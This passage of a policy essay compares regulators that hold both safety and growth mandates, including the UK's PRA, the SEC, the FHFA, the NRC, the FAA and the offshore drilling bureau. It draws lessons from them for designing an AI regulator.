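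A regulator may neglect work that is hard to measure in favour of work it can count. According to the same letter, the PRA was cutting about 140 posts, just under 10% of its workforce, and would hold its formal internal review of each firm's risks every two years. These may be sensible savings, but while outsiders can see faster approvals at once, they may not learn whether supervision has become worse until there is a recession, perhaps a decade later.

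The PRA didn't accept every proposal. It declined to set up a large formal scheme for exchanging staff with banks because supervisors might come to share the industry's outlook, and it kept the Basel standards as the basis of its rules for larger lenders. In October, Woods's successor, Katharine Braddick, set out plans for what *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (Norman, 2026) describes as a £2 billion regulatory shake-up.

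### Did the ranking hold for mortgages?

The pressure to support growth affected the cap on large mortgages. In 2014 the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), a Bank of England committee that monitors risks to the whole financial system, recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. For someone who earns £40,000, that means a loan of £180,000 or more. The committee worried that heavily indebted families would cut their spending sharply in a recession, which would make the recession worse and endanger the banks.

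In late 2024 ministers asked regulators for ideas to raise growth. The FCA replied in January 2025, offering to simplify its mortgage rules and open a discussion about the balance between access to loans and the number of defaults. In July the FPC recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15%, as long as the share across all lenders stayed consistent with 15%. The Prudential Regulation Authority immediately offered to waive the old limit for any lender that asked, almost nine months before it consulted the public on a permanent change.

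The Prudential Regulation Authority's consultation paper *CP6/26* (2026) attributes the change to the FPC, not to ministers. It gives a respectable technical reason. The FPC had always cared about the total across lenders, and part of the permitted total went unused because some lenders didn't want to make many large loans and most others stayed a little below the limit for safety. The paper then argues that the change would serve each objective, because more people could buy homes, builders might build more of them, and firms would remain resilient.

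If the total rises too far, the regulators can tell lenders above 15% to come down gradually. In the paper's example, the excess shrinks by a fifth each quarter, so a lender at 25% would go to 23%, then to 21.4%. The regulators didn't fix the fraction in advance, and they will decide when the total has become "inconsistent" with 15%. The FCA's *FG26/11* (2026) confirms that the policy is final and that the PRA will publish the total every quarter.

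The ranking held in the sense that regulators didn't change the 15% limit to support growth. But the amount of risky lending can still rise, because lenders can now use the whole allowance, and the risk can become concentrated in a few banks. The control is also weaker. The old rule stopped each lender at a fixed point, while the new one lets the total exceed the limit before anyone acts, and lenders needn't withdraw offers they have already made. The paper says the change would "preserve" resilience, although the PRA's objective is to "advance" safety and soundness. If preserving safety is enough, regulators can use any room beyond that to support growth.

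However, outsiders will be able to check the total four times a year and will notice if it reaches 18% and the regulators do nothing. The safety goal survived in this case largely because somebody had expressed it as a number in 2014.

A numerical safety standard can later be weakened. In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for banks' capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. A month earlier, in *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), Reeves had told the committee that Britain must now regulate for growth as well as for risk, but the committee had started its review months before she wrote. Woods attributes the cut to better measurement of risk and to some banks becoming less important to the system. He also describes 13% as the level that will "best support long-term UK growth as measured through GDP".

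Measuring both goals by their effect on GDP removes the ranking between them. More capital makes crises rarer but loans more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis costs 60% of a year's GDP and that an extra percentage point of capital cuts the yearly chance of one from 1.2% to 1.1%. The extra point is then worth 0.06% of GDP a year. If more expensive loans cost 0.08% of GDP a year, the committee should reject it. If a crisis would cost a full year's GDP, the extra point would be worth 0.1%, and the committee should accept it. This method is reasonable for banks, since the main harm from a banking crisis is lost income. It would suit AI badly, because GDP is a poor measure of what people lose in a pandemic.

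### How the SEC lost a rule in court

American law gives the Securities and Exchange Commission a duty that looks even milder than Britain's. Since 1996, whenever the commission makes a rule and must judge whether it is in the public interest, it has had to consider the protection of investors and whether the rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Congress didn't tell the commission how to consider these factors or how much weight to give them.

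In 2010 the commission adopted a rule on elections to company boards. Shareholders who want to replace a director normally must pay for their own campaign, while the board's candidates appear on a ballot the company pays for. Under the new rule, investors who had held at least 3% of the votes for three years could put their own candidates on the company's ballot, for up to a quarter of the seats. Congress had expressly authorised such a rule a few weeks earlier, in the Dodd-Frank Act. Two business groups, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, sued.

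In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down. It held that the commission had a "unique obligation" to consider the rule's economic effects and had failed to meet it. The judges found several faults:

- The commission suggested that boards might not spend much on opposing shareholders' candidates, without evidence for this. Opponents had supplied figures from earlier contests that ran from $800,000 to $14 million.
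- It relied on two studies that the judges found unpersuasive to argue that dissident directors improve a company's performance, and gave too little weight to studies that found the opposite.
- It didn't properly address the worry that union and state pension funds would use the rule to win concessions unrelated to the share price.
- It assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it described the benefits, and seldom when it estimated the costs.

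The last fault was real, and a court might have objected to it under ordinary administrative law. The others are more debatable. Cox and Baucom (2012), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nothing in the history of the 1996 law suggested that Congress wanted judges to review the commission's economics so closely, and that the court had substituted its own policy judgement for the agency's. Coates (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, worked through several financial rules and concluded that precise figures for their costs and benefits would mostly be guesses. The judges were hardly better placed than the commission to rank studies of corporate governance.

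Defenders of the ruling reply that an agency with power over every listed company should have to show the analysis behind its rules. The commission issued guidance in 2012 that gave its economists a larger role. It never appealed the ruling or rewrote the rule. After pension funds campaigned for similar terms, many large companies adopted them voluntarily, usually with the same 3% and three-year thresholds. This makes the predictions of serious harm look exaggerated, though it doesn't prove that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs.

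### Why a duty to consider growth invites lawsuits

The business groups only had to show that the commission had considered capital formation inadequately, not that the rule was bad for capital formation or for investors. Every additional matter that an agency must consider gives opponents another chance to find a gap in its reasoning, and a court can strike down the whole rule over such a gap. The same court had already ruled against the commission on two rules partly on this ground, one on mutual funds in 2005 and one on annuities in 2010. In 2023 a different appeals court struck down its rule on disclosing share buybacks because the commission had not substantiated the benefits or answered comments properly.

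In practice the duty favours inaction, even though it also applies to rules that loosen protection. If the commission makes no rule, there is no analysis for anyone to challenge. A strict rule also tends to impose costs on a few companies that know what they will pay and can afford lawyers, while its benefits are spread over millions of investors who may never hear of it.

British regulators face less pressure from the courts than American ones do. A bank can ask a court to review a rule, but British judges seldom second-guess how a regulator weighed the evidence, so the pressure comes mostly from ministers and parliamentary committees. The court pressure in the United States is less visible to voters than this political pressure and can be more final.

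A duty to support growth would make it especially hard for an AI regulator to defend safety rules. Suppose Congress told the regulator to consider innovation whenever it made a rule, and the regulator then required tests that cost developers $300 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the tests would be worth the money if they lowered its yearly probability by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about one in 33,000. Nobody could demonstrate a reduction that small, so the regulator would have to defend a guess about the benefits against costs that developers could document.

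Congress could prevent much of this when it drafts the law. In 2014 the court that had decided *Business Roundtable* rejected an economic challenge to another SEC rule, which made companies disclose whether their products contained minerals from the war in Congo. The commission had estimated costs of billions of dollars and couldn't quantify the benefits. But Congress had required the rule and had already decided that disclosure would do some good, so the commission didn't have to prove it. The court did strike down a different part of the rule on free speech grounds. In *Business Roundtable*, Congress had only permitted a rule on board elections. An AI law could require certain safeguards outright. For other rules, it could let the regulator calculate how much risk a rule must remove to be worth its cost and explain why a reduction of that size is plausible. American agencies have done this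 for rules against terrorism.

### Housing finance and the choice of who pays

The winners and losers are easier to identify in the conflict facing the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which The American Interest discusses as one of Tucker's cases. The agency oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. The 2008 law that created the agency requires its director to keep the two companies safe and sound, and to ensure they support a liquid and resilient housing market, including for low- and moderate-income families. When the companies nearly collapsed that September, the agency took control of them, with a duty to preserve their assets. Taxpayers eventually put in about $190 billion. Another law required the agency to seek to maximise help for struggling homeowners.

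By 2012 millions of Americans owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth. If a family owed $250,000 on a house worth $200,000, Fannie Mae could forgive some of the debt in the hope that the family would keep paying the rest. The Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, urged Fannie Mae's regulator to allow this and offered to pay part of the cost. He argued that it might help up to half a million homeowners and would save taxpayers about $1 billion. The regulator's acting director, Edward DeMarco, refused. He thought the gains were too small and uncertain, and feared that people who could afford their payments would stop making them to qualify.

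The next permanent director, Mel Watt, approved a limited version in 2016, for an estimated 33,000 borrowers. The decisions differed partly because house prices had recovered and a small, closed programme gave people little reason to default on purpose. But the two men also seem to have weighed the goals differently. The law allowed both decisions, and no legislator voted on which policy to apply. A family that lost its home in 2013 might have kept it under the later policy.

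The director also lost independence in 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* that the president could dismiss the director at will. President Biden replaced the incumbent the same day.

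## Nuclear and aviation regulators: safety separated from promotion

Britain gave its financial regulators a promotional goal, whereas Congress has sometimes taken one away from a safety regulator, most thoroughly in nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged companies to build reactors and regulated reactor safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over as regulator. According to its *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

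### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The AEC also developed nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom*, a history on the NRC's website, finds that the agency gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, and less to regulation. This fits Tucker's view that officials with several missions favour the most salient one.

According to *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its assumptions about emergency cooling, which is meant to stop a reactor core from melting if normal cooling fails.

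President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The following January, the NRC took over safety and a new research agency took over development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Congress split the AEC partly to separate "the regulator from the promoter", which the NRC (2014) credits in a blog post with ensuring credible oversight. It also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research into one agency, which the Arab oil embargo had just made urgent. A U.S. Senate committee's report listed this as the first of the bill's two purposes, and Congress might well have reorganised the AEC even if nobody had complained about safety.

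The split also didn't change the regulator immediately, because the NRC inherited most of the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The president's commission on the accident concluded that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the new agency.

### Adequate protection and the cost of going further

The NRC later wrote that the 1974 Act had charged it with "only one mission", to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. That standard comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and Congress never defined it.

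The leading decision on whether the NRC may consider cost is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It concerned "backfitting", or ordering changes to plants that already have a licence. The commission on Three Mile Island thought the NRC's original backfitting rule, from 1970, had not made the agency consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The head of the NRC's own task force on regulatory reform complained in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe.

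The NRC adopted a new rule that year. It would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased safety and the increase justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the law never allowed the NRC to consider cost in these decisions. The court took a middle position and read the law as having two layers:

1. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, whatever the cost.
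2. It may also order improvements beyond that level, and for these it may weigh cost against benefit as strictly as it likes.

Suppose the NRC decides that adequate protection means surviving eight hours without outside electricity. A plant that needs $200 million of new equipment to do this must buy it or close. If a further $50 million would let the plant survive for 24 hours, the NRC can order that too, but only if it finds that the extra safety is substantial and worth the money.

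The 1985 rule exempted backfits that were necessary for adequate protection. But in explaining the rule, the NRC indicated that it would apply the cost test whenever it reconsidered what adequate protection required. It might then have left a newly discovered danger outside the standard because the remedy was expensive. The court therefore struck the rule down. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) notes that one judge thought the two sides had not really disagreed about adequate protection. In 1988 the NRC adopted a clearer rule that barred it from considering cost when defining or enforcing adequate protection, and the court upheld that rule the next year.

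This law avoids two weaknesses of the FRONTIER Act's benefit test. A plant's profits can't excuse it from the first layer, and the regulator can use the second to order a cheap safeguard that the first doesn't require, though it doesn't have to. But the court also said that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and it let the NRC set the level. Officials can't cite cost when they set the standard, but those who worry about it can still choose a looser standard and defend it on safety grounds. The Environmental Protection Agency has much the same freedom after *Whitman*.

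### A number for "safe enough"

The NRC came closest to stating an acceptable risk level in 1986. The idea of setting one came largely from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts it must consult by law. In 1976 the committee suggested that an accident as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. After Three Mile Island it drew up a full set of trial limits. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes setting such limits as a "predominantly social and political task".

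The commissioners nevertheless did it themselves. They adopted two general goals, that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that its risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to make electricity. They then set two numerical health objectives, and benchmarks for the reactor itself followed:

| What the figure limits | Level | Status |
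|---|---|---|
| An average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | Objective, 1986 |
| Nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from the plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes | Objective, 1986 |
| A large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year | Proposed guideline, 1986 |
| Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Benchmark, 1990 |
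| Failure of the containment building after core damage | 1 in 10 | Objective for new designs, 1990 |

"Nearby" means within one mile for prompt deaths and ten miles for cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first objective allows a risk of roughly one in two million a year. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the second allows about one in 500,000. Many people in the industry had wanted 1% instead of 0.1%, and Congress didn't vote on either figure.

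The benchmarks exist because the health objectives are hard to calculate. The number of deaths depends on the wind, the local population and how quickly people leave, while core damage depends only on the plant. But multiplying the last two figures gives a containment failure once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the guideline allows for a large release, although not every failure would cause a large release. The NRC spent years trying to define a large release and gave up in 1993, after its staff found that, under any definition, the guideline was far stricter than the health objectives.

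These goals resemble what Tucker calls a rule for the objective, except that the agency chose them itself and they aren't binding. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing standards. They also refused to write a general definition of adequate protection or to link it directly to the goals. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge its regulations as a whole and to decide which further improvements deserve a cost-benefit analysis. A resident who believed that a particular plant exceeded the 0.1% goal could not get the plant closed on that ground alone.

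### Estimating an accident that hasn't happened

If each of the roughly 94 American power reactors only just met the benchmark for core damage, one core would suffer severe damage about once a century. Nobody can check such a target by waiting, so engineers calculate the risk instead. The NRC published the first full study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The method has four steps:

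1. List the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each event, list the safety systems that would have to fail before the core was damaged.
3. Estimate each system's chance of failure from records of similar pumps, valves and human operators.
4. Multiply the figures along each path to an accident, then add up the paths.

For example, suppose a plant loses electricity from the grid once in ten years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and operators fail to restore power in time once in ten attempts. The yearly chance of core damage along this path is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 250,000.

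This multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose instead that a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators once in a thousand years, and that operators then have an even chance of restoring power. The chance of losing power this way and failing to restore it is one in 2,000 per year, which is 125 times the first estimate and five times the benchmark. An analyst who left out the flood would have wrongly concluded that the plant was very safe.

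Something similar happened at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started as they should, but the operators misread their instruments and throttled the pumps. The 1975 study had ranked small leaks and human error as greater risks than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, so it was useful for deciding where to look. Its overall risk estimates were less reliable. Outside reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated how uncertain they were, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before the accident.

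A calculation can also make a plant look better than it is. The NRC's advisory committee acknowledged in 1987 that the methods dealt mainly with a plant's design and largely left out how well people ran it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* makes a similar criticism and counts the violations and the design and construction errors that plants had reported to the NRC.

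The accident record is too short to settle whether the estimates are right. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three severe accidents, including Chernobyl in 1986 and counting the Fukushima meltdowns as one. At a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number was about 1.5, and the chance of three or more was about 18%. The record therefore looks somewhat worse than the benchmark but is compatible with it, and neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima had to meet American rules. Whether or not AI risk can be estimated in this way, nuclear engineers at least have decades of records on pumps and valves to base their estimates on.

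Fukushima also showed that the goals don't cover contaminated land. The accident forced more than 150,000 people to leave their homes, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness. A similar accident could do enormous damage without breaching either of the NRC's health objectives. In 2012, NRC staff offered the commissioners several options, including work towards a goal for land contamination. The commissioners chose only to update the guidance on counting economic losses, which the NRC considers in the second layer but not in the first.

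### Promotional goals return in 2024 and 2025

In the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, Congress required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating in a way that is "efficient" and "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

Hanson (2025), the NRC's chair at the time, thought this changed little. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, he pointed out that an early draft would have amended the 1974 Act itself, while the final law changed only the mission statement and required it to stay consistent with the older acts. He also argued that a ban on unnecessary limits implies that some limits are necessary. Another NRC document on the same vote describes the law more broadly, as a clear direction not to lose sight of nuclear energy's strategic importance. *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*,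 by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, starts from the view that the whole act exists to advance the benefits of nuclear energy.

The commissioners chose a more promotional text than Hanson wanted. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, the old statement described licensing and regulating nuclear materials to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Under the new one, the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment". Hanson had called the last phrase redundant, because the law lets the NRC consider only health and safety when it decides what protection is adequate.

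President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025). It declares that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" and requires the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety. It also sets a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and an 18-month deadline for deciding on any new reactor. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) calls this "balancing safety concerns" with nuclear energy's benefits. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Hanson, by then an ordinary commissioner, who said the president had given no cause.

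An executive order can't repeal a statute, and this one applies only so far as the law allows, so the 1987 ruling still bars the NRC from lowering adequate protection to save money. But the order also directs the NRC to reconsider how dangerous radiation is and to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". If the NRC concludes that a danger is smaller than it had thought, it can relax its adequate-protection requirements without mentioning cost. The change may sometimes be scientifically justified, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the NRC made it because of the evidence or to promote nuclear power, since the same order calls for both.

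### The new rules of 2026

The NRC spent most of 2026 turning the order into regulations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from the summer. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* links another proposal, from September, to the order's aim of encouraging new nuclear power. On 22 October, the NRC completed its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies support a licence application with test data from military or Energy Department reactors, though they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that affect safety. The order's deadline for finishing the whole revision was 23 November.

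In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the advisory committee that had pressed it to adopt numerical goals. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee's chairman supported the change. Narrower reviews will save time on familiar designs, but fewer independent experts will look for mistakes in them.

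The most contested proposal concerns radiation. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) explains that American facilities have had to keep exposure not only below a maximum dose but "as low as reasonably achievable" below it. The NRC wants to keep the dose limits but replace the second requirement with specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in late August that the NRC was preparing to go ahead.

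The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is "just removing the ambiguity". A dose limit is indeed clearer, because anyone with a dosimeter can check it, while people can argue for years about what is reasonably achievable. But the old rule also requires worthwhile precautions when doses are already below the limit, which a limit alone doesn't. Suppose a worker receives 20 millisieverts a year, well below the limit of 50, and a $1,000 shield would halve the dose. If harm is proportional to dose, as the NRC's model has long assumed, the shield would spare the worker roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer for each year of work, which is easily worth $1,000.

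The order calls that model unsound at low doses, and scientists do disagree about the effects of very small doses. But if no dose is completely safe, choosing a limit is partly a political decision, as it was for ozone in *Whitman*.

### Did a single safety goal stifle nuclear power?

The order blames the NRC for protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the downsides of doing so. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The law firm Van Ness Feldman says Congress has sent a strong message that the NRC's "highly risk-averse approach" is incompatible with clean energy goals.

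The public blames a regulator for an accident but seldom for a plant that nobody built, even though other sources of electricity also kill people. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee cited an estimate that coal pollution kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the NRC refused or delayed a reactor and a company burned coal instead, between 8 and 160 people might die each year, and none of those deaths would count against the NRC's single goal.

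The NRC's own findings also support the critics. In 1990 the commissioners noted that the plants they had sampled did better than the health objectives required. They added that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism". A binding number could have protected companies from excessive demands as well as the public from weak ones.

Still, the construction figures are poor evidence that the mandate caused the decline. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. Construction costs had already begun to climb steeply in the late 1960s, when the regulator still had a duty to promote nuclear power. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors cost more than twice the original estimate,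 and the owners of the V.C. Summer reactors abandoned them half-built after spending about $9 billion. The NRC also licensed new reactors in Michigan and Florida that their owners never built.

Safety rules added to costs, especially when the NRC changed them during construction, but a safety-only mandate didn't require those changes. The law doesn't demand zero risk, and once protection is adequate, it lets the NRC limit any further improvement because of cost. The NRC's 1986 safety goals also compare the risks of nuclear power with those of competing ways to generate electricity. If the NRC was too cautious, Congress could have set the acceptable level of risk itself, along with a deadline for decisions. Adding a promotional goal is a less precise remedy because it doesn't specify how much more risk the regulator should accept.

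### Aviation after 1996

From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, an FAA office had suggested that the agency consider whether the airline still deserved its certificate. Right after the crash, the transportation secretary assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but the FAA grounded the airline in June.

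That October Congress made safety and security the highest priorities in aviation and deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties. The change was smaller than people often assume, because the FAA must still by law encourage and develop civil aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they didn't intend to change how the agency worked. They wanted to address a public perception of conflict.

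Flying became much safer over the next decade. In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and the FAA and the airlines later reported reducing the risk of death by 83%. Better cockpit warning systems and the sharing of safety data are more likely causes than the deletion of one word from the FAA's mandate, and accident rates also fell in many other countries. The target may have helped, since it gave the FAA and the airlines a measurable goal.

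Taking "promoting" out of the law didn't stop the FAA from deferring to companies. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The change in the law may still have reduced such deference, but nobody knows how the FAA would have behaved with its old duties.

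### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service had a stronger reason to be lenient. This bureau of the Interior Department leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their operations for safety. On 20 April 2010 a well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The interior secretary ordered the bureau broken up within a month, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety.

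The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come before safety for years. It also blamed the companies for several bad decisions, and the government for giving the bureau too little money and expertise. For example, the crew had misread a crucial pressure test, and the bureau had no rule requiring that test or explaining how to run it. An agency with safety as its only goal might have written such a rule, but it might also have lacked the engineers to do so.

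The safety record after the break-up can't show whether separating safety from promotion helped. Governments usually reorganise a regulator just after a disaster, and because disasters are rare, the next few years will probably look better whatever they do. The federal government also tightened the rules on well design and hired more inspectors at about the same time, and BP's bill of more than $60 billion gave every oil company a new reason to be careful.

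Comparing the old bureau's regional offices is more informative. In 2010 the bureau had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, but five for 23 off the Pacific coast. Both offices had the same conflicting goals, so the goals alone can't explain why inspectors were so much scarcer in the Gulf.

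## Research on agencies with several goals

The Atomic Energy Commission and the offshore drilling bureau are famous because they failed, so they may not show how agencies with several goals usually perform. In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a dissertation that later became a book, Carrigan looked for a wider pattern across 144 American federal agencies.

### Do mixed agencies perform worse?

From 2002 to 2008 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, rated almost every federal programme in consultation with the agency that ran it. Each rating included a results score from 0 to 100, and Carrigan combined these scores for 1,062 programmes into one score per agency. He also used a survey in which federal employees reported whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities.

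| What the agency does | Number of agencies | Average score for results | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the rest. The gap was much the same after Carrigan allowed for each agency's budget and political leaning, though with so few agencies the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points. The ratings were also imperfect. OMB, which worked for President George W. Bush, gave noticeably higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. A Cato Institute review of the book concedes that a regulator might score well by efficiently destroying an industry. Congress may also have given mixed agencies harder jobs to begin with.

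Carrigan found no sign in the scores that mixed agencies neglect regulation for the sake of their other work, although that is the usual account. They did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and their other ones (48.2). But the ratings covered only written goals, so an agency that carried out every planned inspection and missed a new danger could still have scored well.

Most other combinations, such as research with grants, did no significant harm. Carrigan (2018) argues in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. A body that had to both help AI developers grow and stop them from releasing dangerous models would be in this position.

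Confusion among staff explains a small part of the problem. When Carrigan controlled for how well employees understood their agency's goals, the gap shrank by only 14%, and when he compared agencies within the same department, employees' understanding explained almost none of it.

*Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) distinguishes several kinds of ambiguity, including having too many priorities, having a law that leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and lacking objective measures of success. It compares these with employees' ratings of their agency's management, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Loose laws and a lack of objective measures were associated with worse ratings on all four. Having many priorities was associated with worse ratings of management, but less consistently with the rest. Employees' opinions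 are weak evidence of what an agency achieves, but these results suggest that cutting the number of goals will help less if the remaining one is vague or hard to check.

### What Carrigan makes of the drilling bureau

Carrigan also studied the drilling bureau, the Minerals Management Service, and doubts that collecting revenue harmed safety as much as the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill thought. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, over a thousand miles from the Gulf. They had different skills from the offshore staff, and the two groups' computer systems were poorly connected. Congress mostly criticised the bureau's revenue collection, which would be odd if the bureau had sacrificed safety to collect revenue well. Auditors had trouble partly because offshore staff failed to pass on corrected production figures.

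The pattern of criticism is weaker evidence than it looks, because an audit can find missing revenue, while careless safety oversight may go unnoticed until a well blows out.

The staff who leased the seabed did work closely with the safety staff, so a conflict was more likely there. Carrigan attributes much of the bureau's leniency to politics. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil, and a 2006 law opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been closed to companies. He thinks a separate safety agency might have given in to the same pressure, though he accepts that separation could have protected its officials somewhat. In a related argument about financial regulators, *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* claims that when legislators leave the priorities ambiguous, the agency picks one, and its choice depends on its history, political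 control and economic turbulence.

### How counting one goal draws effort from another

In 1991 two economists, Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how an employee can neglect part of a job without being lazy or corrupt. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, a law article, applies the argument to government agencies. For an AI regulator it would run as follows:

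1. The legislature wants more AI products and fewer catastrophes, and delegates both goals to one agency.
2. It can't watch how officials spend their time, so it judges them by results. It rewards good results with money and praise, and punishes bad ones with budget cuts and hostile hearings.
3. It can count product launches, but it can't count catastrophes avoided. If careful work cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one rises only from about 90% to 95%, so a clean record proves little.
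4. Officials have limited time. A week spent speeding up an approval is a week not spent looking for dangers.
5. An official who moves that week from safety to approvals gains a result everyone can see, and loses almost nothing that anyone can see.

This distortion can arise without industry influence, though such influence would make it worse. Biber points out that it can arise even if officials want exactly what the legislature wants, because the legislature can't be sure that they do and so rewards what it can measure. Officials who didn't care about budgets or careers wouldn't be affected, but an agency can't do much without a budget.

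The model also shows how strongly to reward the visible task. In a simplified version, where launches are perfectly measurable and safety work is not measurable at all, the best reward for each additional launch is:

r = B − kS

Here B is the value of the launch to society, S is the value of a week of safety work, and k is the number of weeks of safety work the launch displaces. Suppose a launch is worth $50 million and a week of safety work is worth $6 million. If each launch displaces five weeks of safety work, the best reward is equivalent to $20 million, less than the launch is worth. If it displaces ten weeks, the best reward is equivalent to minus $10 million, so the legislature should discourage the agency from pursuing launches.

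*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* can explain why employers pay fixed wages even in jobs where they have good measures of output. A bonus for the measurable part of the job would lead workers to neglect the rest, and the harm would outweigh the benefit. An AI regulator with a promotional goal and a published count of approvals would have an incentive much like that bonus. Britain's financial regulators already publish their approval times.

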